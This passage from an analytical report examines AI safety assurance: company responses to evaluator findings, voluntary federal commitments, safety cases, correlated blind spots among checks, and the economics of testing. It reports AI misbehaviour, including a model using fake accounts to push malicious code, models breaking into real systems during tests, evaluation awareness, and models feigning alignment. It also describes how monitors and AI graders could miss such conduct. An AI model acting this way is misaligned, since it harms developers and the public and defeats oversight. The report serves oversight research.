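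Most findings needed no response, so the researchers narrowed the sample. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly credited the finding. The mitigation also had to be proportionate to the risk.

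| What the researchers looked for | Number of findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant-risk findings with a qualifying company response | 25 of 179 | 14% |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 of 179 | 86% |
| Adverse findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 of 211 | 19% |
| Adverse findings that led to binding policy action | 1 of 211 | 0.5% |

The 86 percent with no response would include cases where a company fixed a flaw quietly or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, so it is not the share of warnings that companies ignored. Developers have good reasons to keep some fixes quiet, since describing one may help an attacker. Some evaluators also report problems privately first, and the developer may have fixed the flaw before publication.

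However, the record would look good only if silent repairs were very common. Suppose companies fixed half of the 179 problems, or about 90. They documented 25 repairs in a way that met the study's test, so they would have made about 65, or 72 percent of the repairs, without giving the public a way to connect them to the findings. Even then, customers and regulators could not tell those repaired problems from ignored ones.

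Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, signed the open letter and had previously argued for deeper access for auditors, so he probably expected to find problems. But the counts are useful even to readers who disagree with his proposals. The researchers compare AI oversight with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up. An easy first step would be to require each company to answer every serious finding in writing by a fixed date, saying what it changed or why it changed nothing. The evaluator could then retest the model. This would make the next study much easier to interpret, though it would not force a company to fix anything.

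### What the present rules can stop

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later commitments. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

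1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

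This is a sensible design, and it closely resembles how large companies manage financial risk. The external auditor can report a failure to the company's directors, who have the authority to act on it, but no outsider can overrule them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord originally had no dates. In early December the six companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

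| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

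These commitments are also voluntary, and they set no date for the auditors to finish. Oddly, companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have the internal standards that an auditor would check. A company could meet every deadline by hiring a friendly firm to compare its controls with the company's own undemanding standards. The deadlines will still achieve something if companies publish their auditors' names, terms and fees, because outsiders could then compare these details with the five conditions in the open letter.

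Illinois has gone further. Its law, SB 315, requires annual audits of large developers from 2028, so a developer cannot simply cancel the audit after a bad report. But the audits do not approve models for release. Companies now release several models a year, so one could go on sale, cause harm and be replaced between two audits.

Federal testing has the opposite weakness, since it can take place before a release but depends on the developer's consent. In August 2024, the predecessor of CAISI, the government's testing centre, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary and give CAISI no veto, and the 30-day testing window in Trump's order of June 2026 is also voluntary. The government has not disclosed its testing framework under that order, so outsiders cannot know which model behaviour would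 alarm officials, or whether officials would treat two companies alike.

| Arrangement | Is it binding on developers? | Does it let anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | No outsider; a company's own board can |
| December and January deadlines | No | No |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Yes, for large developers | The audits are annual and are not a condition of release |
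| CAISI testing agreements | No, companies choose to take part | No |
| Federal testing under the June 2026 order | No, participation is voluntary | No |

The government nevertheless forced Claude Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls in response to the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. An outside finding can therefore have drastic consequences when an official with binding power acts on it. But export controls are poorly suited to this purpose because they restrict which foreigners may receive a technology. A company that could reliably check its users' nationality might have kept selling the same model to Americans.

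Members of Congress have proposed more direct powers. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Licence conditions would include testing before deployment and reporting incidents. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would instead create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

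The 2025 bill is stricter than any of the voluntary arrangements, because a developer could not decline the tests. However, its ban applies only if the developer does not take part or withholds information the government asks for. The bill sets no score that a model must achieve, so a company that cooperated fully and got an alarming result could still release the model.

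## Combining the evidence into one judgement of risk

Someone has to weigh test scores, red-team reports, interpretability findings and audit results together to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Developers use two kinds of document to make that judgement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report estimates how much risk a company's models pose, usually for several kinds of harm, and may contain something close to a safety case for each.

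The nuclear and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case for an AI system has four parts: the objectives the system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

The kind of safety argument a developer can make depends on how capable the model is. For a weak model, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an argument for cyberattacks, and spells out reasoning that developers had left implicit when they published evaluation results. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue either that safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. The second of these arguments barely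 addresses misuse, because the bad intentions come from the user.

### A small case for the biological-weapon claim

The claim that a new model will not help a novice make a biological weapon is too vague for a safety case. A better claim would be that, for the next six months, this version of the model with this version of the filter will not raise a novice's chance of making a biological weapon by more than an agreed amount. That amount has to come from a standard, or from the developer if no standard exists.

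Arguing that the model lacks the ability would be simplest, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was inconclusive and used models from mid-2025. The developer therefore has to rely on safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how to do this for a hypothetical large-scale harm, by breaking a broad claim into smaller ones that somebody can test. A short version for the weapon claim might look like this:

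| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the ways a novice would seek help | Outside biologists and security specialists review the threat model | A plausible route nobody tested, such as spreading the project over several accounts |
| A novice cannot get past the safeguards | Red teams report how many expert hours each jailbreak took, and evaluators test the filter on a secret set of requests | A universal jailbreak that a novice can copy from a website |
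| The safeguards cover every route to the model | An auditor lists the routes from billing records and tests each one | One product with the filter switched off |
| Nobody can run the model without the safeguards | A security audit checks who can reach the weights | A stolen copy of the weights |
| The company can repair a new jailbreak before many people use it | Timed drills and records of past repairs | A repair that takes longer than the case allows |

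The example safety case allows the developer one month to notice a rising risk and change its deployment, which it describes as an arbitrary figure. A real developer would need to justify its own figure with drills.

Developers should fill in the right-hand column before they run any tests, for the same reason that they should fix thresholds in advance.

The argument for the top claim works only if all five sub-claims are true, so excellent protection against theft can't make up for a filter that isn't running. If the developer is 95 percent sure of each sub-claim, and its doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. If any sub-claim is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though a disaster won't necessarily follow.

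Anthropic faced a failed sub-claim of this kind when it discovered the eleven-month gap in its biological filters. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Raising the rating was the right response to the evidence, but people who had used the earlier one had relied on a claim that was false at the time.

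### What each tool can support

Interpretability is missing from the small case because current methods add little to an argument about safeguards. They would be more useful if the developer claimed that the model lacked dangerous knowledge or that it behaved well when it was not under test. The tools differ considerably in which claims they can support:

| | The model lacks a dangerous ability | The safeguards resist attack | Good behaviour in tests will continue in use | The developer's account is accurate |
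|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Moderate support, if more elicitation stops raising the score | Support for ordinary requests only | Weak support if the model recognises tests | Can expose a false score |
| Red teaming | Can disprove it | The main evidence, in hours of expert effort | Can disprove it | Can expose a false claim about safeguards |
| Interpretability | Weak support, since a search can miss things | Little so far | Moderate support, if researchers intervene on test awareness | Little |
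| Standards | Define the ability and the pass mark | Define the attacker and the effort required | Can require realistic tests | Make different developers' accounts comparable |
| Auditing | Confirms that the tested model is the one in use | Confirms that the safeguards are running | Can compare test results with records of real use | The main evidence |

Some pairs of tools are useful because one checks an assumption behind the other. Behavioural tests rely on the assumption that the model treated the situation as real. Interpretability researchers can check this by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested and rerunning the test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 combined simulated scenarios and interpretability to support one claim.

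Red teamers and evaluators also work well together. A red team might find that a model gives dangerous answers when a request looks like a student's marked homework. Evaluators can then write several hundred requests in that style and measure how often they get dangerous answers, before and after the fix. The red team could not have measured that rate itself, but without its finding, the evaluators would probably never have thought to test requests that look like homework.

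Other combinations work as backups, where two tools could each catch the same flaw. In the hidden-objective experiment, for instance, the successful teams could have found the objective through the model's features, its training data or its answers. When developers talk about layers of defence, they usually mean backups. How much a backup helps depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the other tool.

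### Three checks and a shared blind spot

Suppose a developer uses three checks, and each misses 20 percent of serious flaws. If the misses are independent, the share of flaws that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose that 10 percent of serious flaws are invisible to all three checks for the same reason. This is a common-cause failure, in which one underlying fault defeats several checks at once. Each check still misses 20 percent overall, so it must miss some share *m* of the remaining 90 percent:

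0.10 + 0.90 × *m* = 0.20, which gives *m* ≈ 0.111.

If the checks are independent for those remaining flaws, the share that gets past all three is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10.1 percent.

The developer would see the same 20 percent miss rate for each check in both cases, yet nearly 13 times as many flaws get through in the second. Adding more checks of the same kind barely helps:

| Checks in use | Flaws missed out of 1,000 |
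|---|---|
| One check | 200 |
| Three independent checks | 8 |
| Three checks with the shared blind spot | 101 |
| Four checks with the shared blind spot | 100 |
| Three checks with the shared blind spot, plus a poor one that misses half of all flaws for unrelated reasons | 51 |

The poor check is much worse than the others on its own, but it halves the number of missed flaws because it fails for different reasons. Once a developer has a few decent checks, how differently they fail matters more than how many there are.

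Developers can look for a shared blind spot by planting flaws and recording which ones each check misses. Of 1,000 planted flaws, about 40 would get past both checks if the checks were independent, and about 111 if they shared the blind spot described above. A developer that publishes only each check's own miss rate hides this difference. But nobody can plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of, and those flaws are the most likely to get past every check.

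### Layers that fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to the methods developers use to make models safe. Ten independent techniques that each have a 10 percent chance of failing are far safer than one technique with a 1 percent chance, because all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if the ten always fail together, their combined chance of failure is 10 percent, and the single technique is safer.

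They then compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. The three that are cheapest to add to current models train a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. All three could fail in five of the same conditions:

- The model's abilities grow very large or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
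- Narrow training, for instance on insecure computer code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- The model learns the wrong general lesson from its safety training.

A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than they might expect from the number. A more promising pair combines debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity. In Dung and Mai's table, both clearly fail in only one case, when a model learns the wrong general lesson. However, they knew of no leading model trained through debate, so the pair's promise is mainly theoretical.

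Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It relies on reasoned judgements about each technique rather than measured failure rates, it leaves safety evaluations out of the comparison, and its table and text disagree about two techniques. It is stronger evidence that shared failures deserve study than that any particular pair of methods is safe. Their advice on research priorities still follows from the arithmetic, because a technique that fails for unusual reasons can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

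The International AI Safety Report has supported layered defences for some time. Its *Second Key Update* (2025) found that combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens protection against misuse. The full 2026 report compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The layers include training a model to refuse harmful prompts, filtering its inputs and outputs, and tracking problems after release.

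Those layers may fail on the same requests. If a developer trains both the refusals and the filter on the same collection of dangerous requests, a request unlike any in the collection could get past both. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the 2026 report also calls for making society more resilient through better detection tools and stronger institutions. By the arithmetic above, resilience is a very good kind of layer, because a public health laboratory that spots an outbreak early helps regardless of which jailbreak the attacker used or what the developer's tests missed.

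### Where the five tools share a weakness

Evaluation awareness is the most worrying shared cause of failure, because it can undermine evaluations, automated red teaming and any audit that relies on them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's assessment of the model's alignment.

Risk can be hard to judge even when everyone has seen the behaviour. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. More tests of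 the same kind wouldn't resolve the disagreement, but intervening on the models' internal activity or examining records of real use might.

A shared threat model can also make several tools fail at once. If the evaluator, the red team and the auditor all assume that a weapon-maker works alone, none of them will notice that four people with separate accounts can each ask for a quarter of the instructions. Their reports would agree, and a board could easily mistake this agreement for strong evidence. Each group should write down its own threat model before it sees the others'.

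Evaluators may also depend on the same material from the developer, or on the same supplier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. One partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration gave the models internet access after they had been told they had none. Running more of that partner's tests would not have helped, and scoring the results repeatedly would not have helped either if every scorer assumed that the targets were simulated.

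Anthropic's search for these cases shows how a second check can help. The company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material to share with METR, and it contained the fourth incident. Preparing for an outside review was a different process from the search, so it did not have the same gap.

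Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring about the transcripts missing from the earlier one, but less so about Claude's reliability as a reviewer. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour by Claude models, it could have missed every case of it in the 9.2 million transcripts.

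Using AI systems as graders creates this weakness in most of the tools. Evaluators use them to score agents, interpretability researchers use them to describe features, and developers use them to review transcripts. A grader from another company would help, though models trained on similar data may share some errors. People should also read a random sample of transcripts, including some that the grader passed, because reading only the flagged ones won't show what it missed.

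### METR's review of a real argument

Anthropic first wrote risk reports for practice. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and another by METR. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* for August 2026 covers several threats and raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

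The argument about misalignment makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts should cause little harm.
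5. Anthropic would probably limit the damage from known or context-dependent misalignment before it became catastrophic.
6. It would be somewhat likely to limit the damage from the pervasive kind.
7. Its threat modelling is good enough.
8. There is little risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned.

Several of these claims back each other up. If the third is wrong and a model is secretly misaligned, it may still lack the skill to do much without being caught, and the company may still contain the damage. The seventh is different because the rest depend on it. If the threat model omitted a danger, every other part of the argument would omit it too.

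In their October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the risk was low, but they credited the models' limited abilities more than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they criticised its monitoring and detection methods. If they are right, the argument depends mainly on something close to the first of its eight claims, and the others add less protection than they appear to. The "low" rating could then stop being valid with the next release, because Anthropic's models keep improving. Anthropic lists among the argument's limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

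Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, which is a serious limitation. A reviewer who has only the developer's document can find weak reasoning in it, but will struggle to find evidence that the developer left out. To find such evidence, METR would have needed to build its own case from logs, tests and interviews. Its agreement is therefore much weaker than independent confirmation, because it rests on the same evidence Anthropic presented. METR had far more access for its November work on automated research.

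### Objections to safety cases

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports their argument. An official British inquiry found this problem in the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the case had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. AI developers have an additional reason for this bias, because a convincing case lets them sell the product.

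Supporters reply that an explicit argument is easier to attack than a general feeling of confidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives this as a main benefit, because developers and outsiders can both find gaps in the reasoning. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research and pointed out that it left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

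This reply is convincing when a critic has time, access and permission to publish. Without such a critic, a safety case may make matters worse by making a hopeful guess look like engineering. A developer could reduce the bias by paying a separate team to argue in writing, from the same evidence, that the model is dangerous, and decision-makers should read both cases.

Another objection is that safety cases seldom make clear how confident anyone is. Anthropic supports its third claim with four arguments. Separately, two of them make unnoticed pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and two make it only "somewhat unlikely", yet together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely". That may be reasonable if the arguments are independent, but a reader can't check it from the wording.

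The combined estimate of risk depends heavily on whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose that, based on one argument, the chance of misalignment is 20 percent, and that three other arguments each rely on a result that is three times as likely from an aligned model as from a misaligned one. If the three results are independent, the chance falls to about 0.9 percent. If they all measure the same thing, it falls only to about 8 percent. Many people would call either figure "unlikely", but a company should treat them very differently.

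Verbal ratings can also hide a loss of confidence. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" in August, but with noticeably less conviction, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

A developer can give a rough estimate of the risk of an event that has never occurred, even without enough data to justify a figure as precise as 0.3 percent. The usual objection is that there is too little data for any number, but the developer could ask ten informed people for separate estimates and publish the range. It could also ask them for predictions that can be checked later, such as whether anyone will find a universal jailbreak within six months, and then report how often they were right.

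*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on AI safety cases for giving too little attention to hazards throughout a system's life. A case written for launch day, like an audit finding, can soon go out of date. The remedy is for staff to maintain the case, with a named person responsible for each sub-claim and a date on which the sub-claim expires unless someone renews it. This would be a lot of work for a company that ships changes every week.

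Even a well-maintained safety case may cover only some of the risks. In 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI* said that a full case covering every risk across a frontier model's life did not seem feasible, and offered its argument about cyber risk as a building block. A partial case is still useful if the developer states its scope clearly.

Finally, a developer may decide in advance that a failed case will not stop it. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, criticised Anthropic for dropping unilateral commitments from the third version of its safety policy. Those commitments were to slow down or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company needed the flexibility. A binding commitment would attach consequences to a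 failed case, but it would also put the people writing the case under more pressure to make it succeed. Someone else should therefore decide whether the case is good enough.

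## Economic benefits, and what assurance adds and costs

A developer that holds back a model because its safety case has failed loses sales, and its customers lose whatever the model would have done for them. Supporters of the five tools argue that this price is worth paying even on purely economic grounds. Their argument makes four claims:

1. AI will bring large economic gains.
2. Distrust and serious accidents would reduce those gains.
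3. Credible testing raises trust and prevents accidents.
4. Testing costs less than the gains it protects.

### Which claims have evidence

Few people dispute that AI will bring economic gains, but their size is very uncertain. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) cites a forecast that AI and other automation will add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth up to 2040. *Viewpoint* (Phillips, 2026) cites a McKinsey figure that 88 percent of organisations report using AI regularly, but this doesn't measure how much they have gained from it.

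The 88 percent figure also slightly weakens the claim about distrust. Almost all of those organisations adopted AI without waiting for thorough audits of frontier developers, so distrust can't have been much of an obstacle to ordinary office use. Distrust probably matters more in hospitals, power grids and other places where a mistake could kill someone. This is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about buyers rather than a count of lost sales.

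The claim that accidents reduce the gains has better historical support. Brundage and colleagues cite the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, as an accident that set back a whole industry, including its safer companies. They also cite China's contaminated milk scandal of 2008, which led to years of distrust that spread to other producers. AI has had no accident on that scale. The nearest equivalent is the government's action against Claude Fable 5, in which every customer lost access to the model because of one disputed finding.

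Testing clearly finds flaws that developers then repair. The evidence that it raises trust comes mostly from analogy. Brundage and colleagues note that leaders of the early aviation industry supported federal safety rules in the 1920s because they thought aeroplanes could not reach their commercial potential without them. That is good evidence of what the industry believed, but measuring how many cautious buyers choose an audited model over a similar unaudited one would give better evidence for AI.

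### How assurance could pay for itself

The simplest saving comes from sharing checks that each buyer would otherwise make alone. In an invented example, 1,000 hospitals want to use the same model and each would spend $200,000 investigating it, or $200 million in all. If a shared audit costs $5 million and each hospital spends another $20,000 confirming that the findings apply to its own use, the total falls to $25 million. Brundage and colleagues expect shared audits to help most where an organisation has little AI safety expertise. The drawback is that an error in the shared audit would mislead every hospital at once, whereas hospitals investigating separately would make different mistakes.

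Audits might also make liability clearer. Courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in using frontier AI, so a company may learn that it was negligent only after something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues argue that relying on a credible audit would let a company document its care in advance. Legal uncertainty can discourage innovation. Patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability law. But a developer that ignored an auditor's warning may be in a worse position in court than one that never commissioned an audit, which gives companies worried about liability a reason to commission narrow audits.

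A third possible benefit is that safer developers would win more business. At present, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one without paying for strong safeguards. If buyers can't tell the two apart, the careful developer has higher costs and no extra sales. Audits would let buyers tell them apart, but only if most developers take part. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that when only a few do, the responsible ones bear a cost that their rivals avoid.

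Good measurement also lets a company restrict only the dangerous requests in a subject instead of the whole subject. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, most biologists got a useful tool back because the company had learned to separate their questions from the dangerous ones. This is the best-documented of the four benefits, although the evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

### What insurers are doing

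Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their willingness to cover AI is a useful measure of trust in it. Many are becoming less willing. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that insurers are increasingly asking American state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions for generative AI. The broadest stops a business's general liability policy from covering bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising from generative AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that she expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon.

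Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that by November AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients had not checked their cover. Other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard, where that silence could lead to a dispute over any claim.

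Insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has a very short loss history. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) covers a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that merely use AI barely appear in it. These businesses may be safe to insure, or their losses may not have reached the courts yet.

An audit could partly make up for the missing history. Suppose an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a $50 million claim is between 0.1 and 2 percent, and cautiously prices the policy at the top of that range. Ignoring the insurer's overheads, the premium is $1 million. If an audit narrows the range to between 0.1 and 0.4 percent, the premium falls to $200,000, even though the business is no safer. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help in this way with policies for both developers and the businesses that build on their models. They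 mention an underwriting standard proposed by AIUC, an AI insurance company that employs two of the paper's many co-authors.

This could work for ordinary accidents, but it will probably do less for frontier risks. Many of the lawsuits are about copyright, and an audit of a model's bioweapon safeguards would not help an insurer price those claims. Insurers also cap what they pay. A policy with a $1 billion limit costs the same whether the worst possible disaster would do $2 billion of damage or $10 trillion, so the premium gives a developer almost no extra reason to prevent the larger one.

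### What assurance costs

Delay may be the largest cost. The federal government's voluntary review, for example, can add up to 30 days. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Little of the review can therefore overlap with development. Nolan also relays a report that employees would have limited access to a model during the review, so the developer might lose some of its own use of the model and up to a month of sales.

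The direct cost of testing is small by comparison. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took one person roughly half a working year, plus time from Anthropic's employees. Even the planned spending in Anthropic's partnership with Accenture is about $400 million a year for the two companies combined.

Such costs are much harder on small companies. A $10 million audit takes 0.1 percent of revenue from a developer with $10 billion in sales, and 10 percent from one with $100 million. Financial auditing has had the same problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened American audit rules after Enron's collapse, required listed companies to pay for an outside audit of their internal controls, but in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest ones.

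Apollo Research nevertheless told NIST that clear standards can help small businesses compete with larger ones, make them less risky to invest in, and spare them the cost of altering products when regulation arrives, but it offered no data. The claim is reasonable for a published test that anyone can run, because a good score can convince customers even if the developer is small and not well known. It is much less convincing for rules that a few large companies discuss with officials in private. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Exempting small developers, as California's revenue threshold does, spares them most of the expense but also leaves them without that approval.

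Over-refusal costs less per day than a delay, but the cost doesn't end. If AI produced benefits of $1 trillion a year and safeguards mistakenly blocked 1 percent of them, the loss would be $10 billion every year.

The harm from false confidence is harder to estimate. Brakes let people drive faster, as NTIA remarked, but people who trust their brakes too much have more accidents. Suppose an audit leads to repairs that make each use of a model 20 percent less likely to cause an accident, and customers use the model twice as much because of the good report. The number of accidents would then rise by 60 percent. That may still be worthwhile if the extra use is valuable and the accidents are minor, but it would be a terrible trade if the accidents kill thousands of people.

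### A break-even example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a new model will bring benefits of $1 trillion a year, and a test delays it by 30 days. If society loses those 30 days of benefits, the delay costs $1 trillion × 30/365, or about $82 billion. The test itself costs another $1 billion. The disaster it might prevent would cost $10 trillion, equivalent to about a million deaths valued at the $10 million per life that American agencies typically use.

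The test pays for itself if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs:

reduction in the chance of disaster > ($82.2 billion + $1 billion) / $10 trillion ≈ 0.83 percentage points

The delay would therefore be justified to cut the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, but not from 0.5 percent to zero.

The answer is very sensitive to what happens to the benefits during those 30 days. Most customers would go on using the previous model, so they would lose only the improvement. Some benefits are also merely postponed. A company that automates its accounts in March instead of February still gets its savings, and the cost of waiting is roughly the interest on them:

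| What the 30 days cost | Delay | Delay plus testing | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the benefits, lost for good | $82.2 billion | $83.2 billion | 0.83 points |
| A tenth of them, because the old model supplies the rest | $8.2 billion | $9.2 billion | 0.09 points |
| Interest at 5 percent, because a year's benefits all arrive 30 days late | $4.1 billion | $5.1 billion | 0.05 points |
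| Nothing, because testing overlaps with development | $0 | $1 billion | 0.01 points |

Treating all the benefits as lost overstates the loss from testing in most cases. It is accurate for some, such as a patient who dies in February because a drug doesn't arrive until March. The last row gives an economic reason to bring evaluators in early, because the same test needs to achieve only about one-eightieth as much if nobody has to wait for it.

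The size of the disaster matters just as much. If it would cost $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the test in the top row would have to cut the disaster's probability by 8.3 percentage points. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers what happens if a regulator or an insurer dramatically overestimates how likely or how severe a catastrophe is. Society could then pay for a long delay that prevents very little. Underestimating the catastrophe would lead to the opposite mistake, and either is easy to make because there are no past cases to learn from.

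### Tests that change no decision

A test reduces risk only if someone acts differently because of the result. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the model has a flaw that would cause the $10 trillion disaster. Suppose also that the test detects the flaw half the time, never raises a false alarm, and leads to a free repair whenever it finds the flaw. The test then cuts the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is worth $100 billion. After the $83 billion cost, society is about $17 billion better off.

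Now change only what the developer does:

- If it would release the model whatever the result, the test prevents nothing and wastes $83 billion.
- If it had already decided to abandon the model, the result is equally useless.
- If it acts on half the warnings, the test is worth $50 billion and no longer covers its cost.

Economists use the term "value of information" for the improvement in decisions that a result makes possible. However accurate the test is, this value can't exceed that of the best decision somebody might make differently because of it. The Belfer Center's study found few documented company responses, which is therefore an economic problem as well as a safety one. Making sure that somebody acts on what evaluators have already found would do more good than spending more on evaluators.

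False alarms also reduce the test's value. If the test wrongly flags 10 percent of sound models, and each false alarm causes another 90 days of lost benefits, the expected cost is about $24 billion, which turns the $17 billion gain into a loss of about $7 billion. A less accurate test may still be worth running if the developer can follow up an alarm within a week.

Businesses that buy AI face a similar choice on a smaller scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, try a limited pilot, or wait. Greater uncertainty about future models makes piloting and waiting more attractive, and a pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of what the firm learns exceeds the pilot's cost. The pilot in this model only teaches the firm how to use AI well, but a hospital could also use one to find out whether the AI is safe.

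### Growth against extinction

The break-even example put a price on the disaster. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied the harder case in which the disaster kills everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, he asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth.

In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. A year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption to the average American today, and that multiple rises as people get richer. The best policy is to keep using AI until the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

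How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being (logarithmic utility), they should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit fades faster (a risk aversion of 2), they should stop after four and a half years and accept only a 4 percent chance. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the target multiple is 5, which is below today's 6, so they should not use AI at all.

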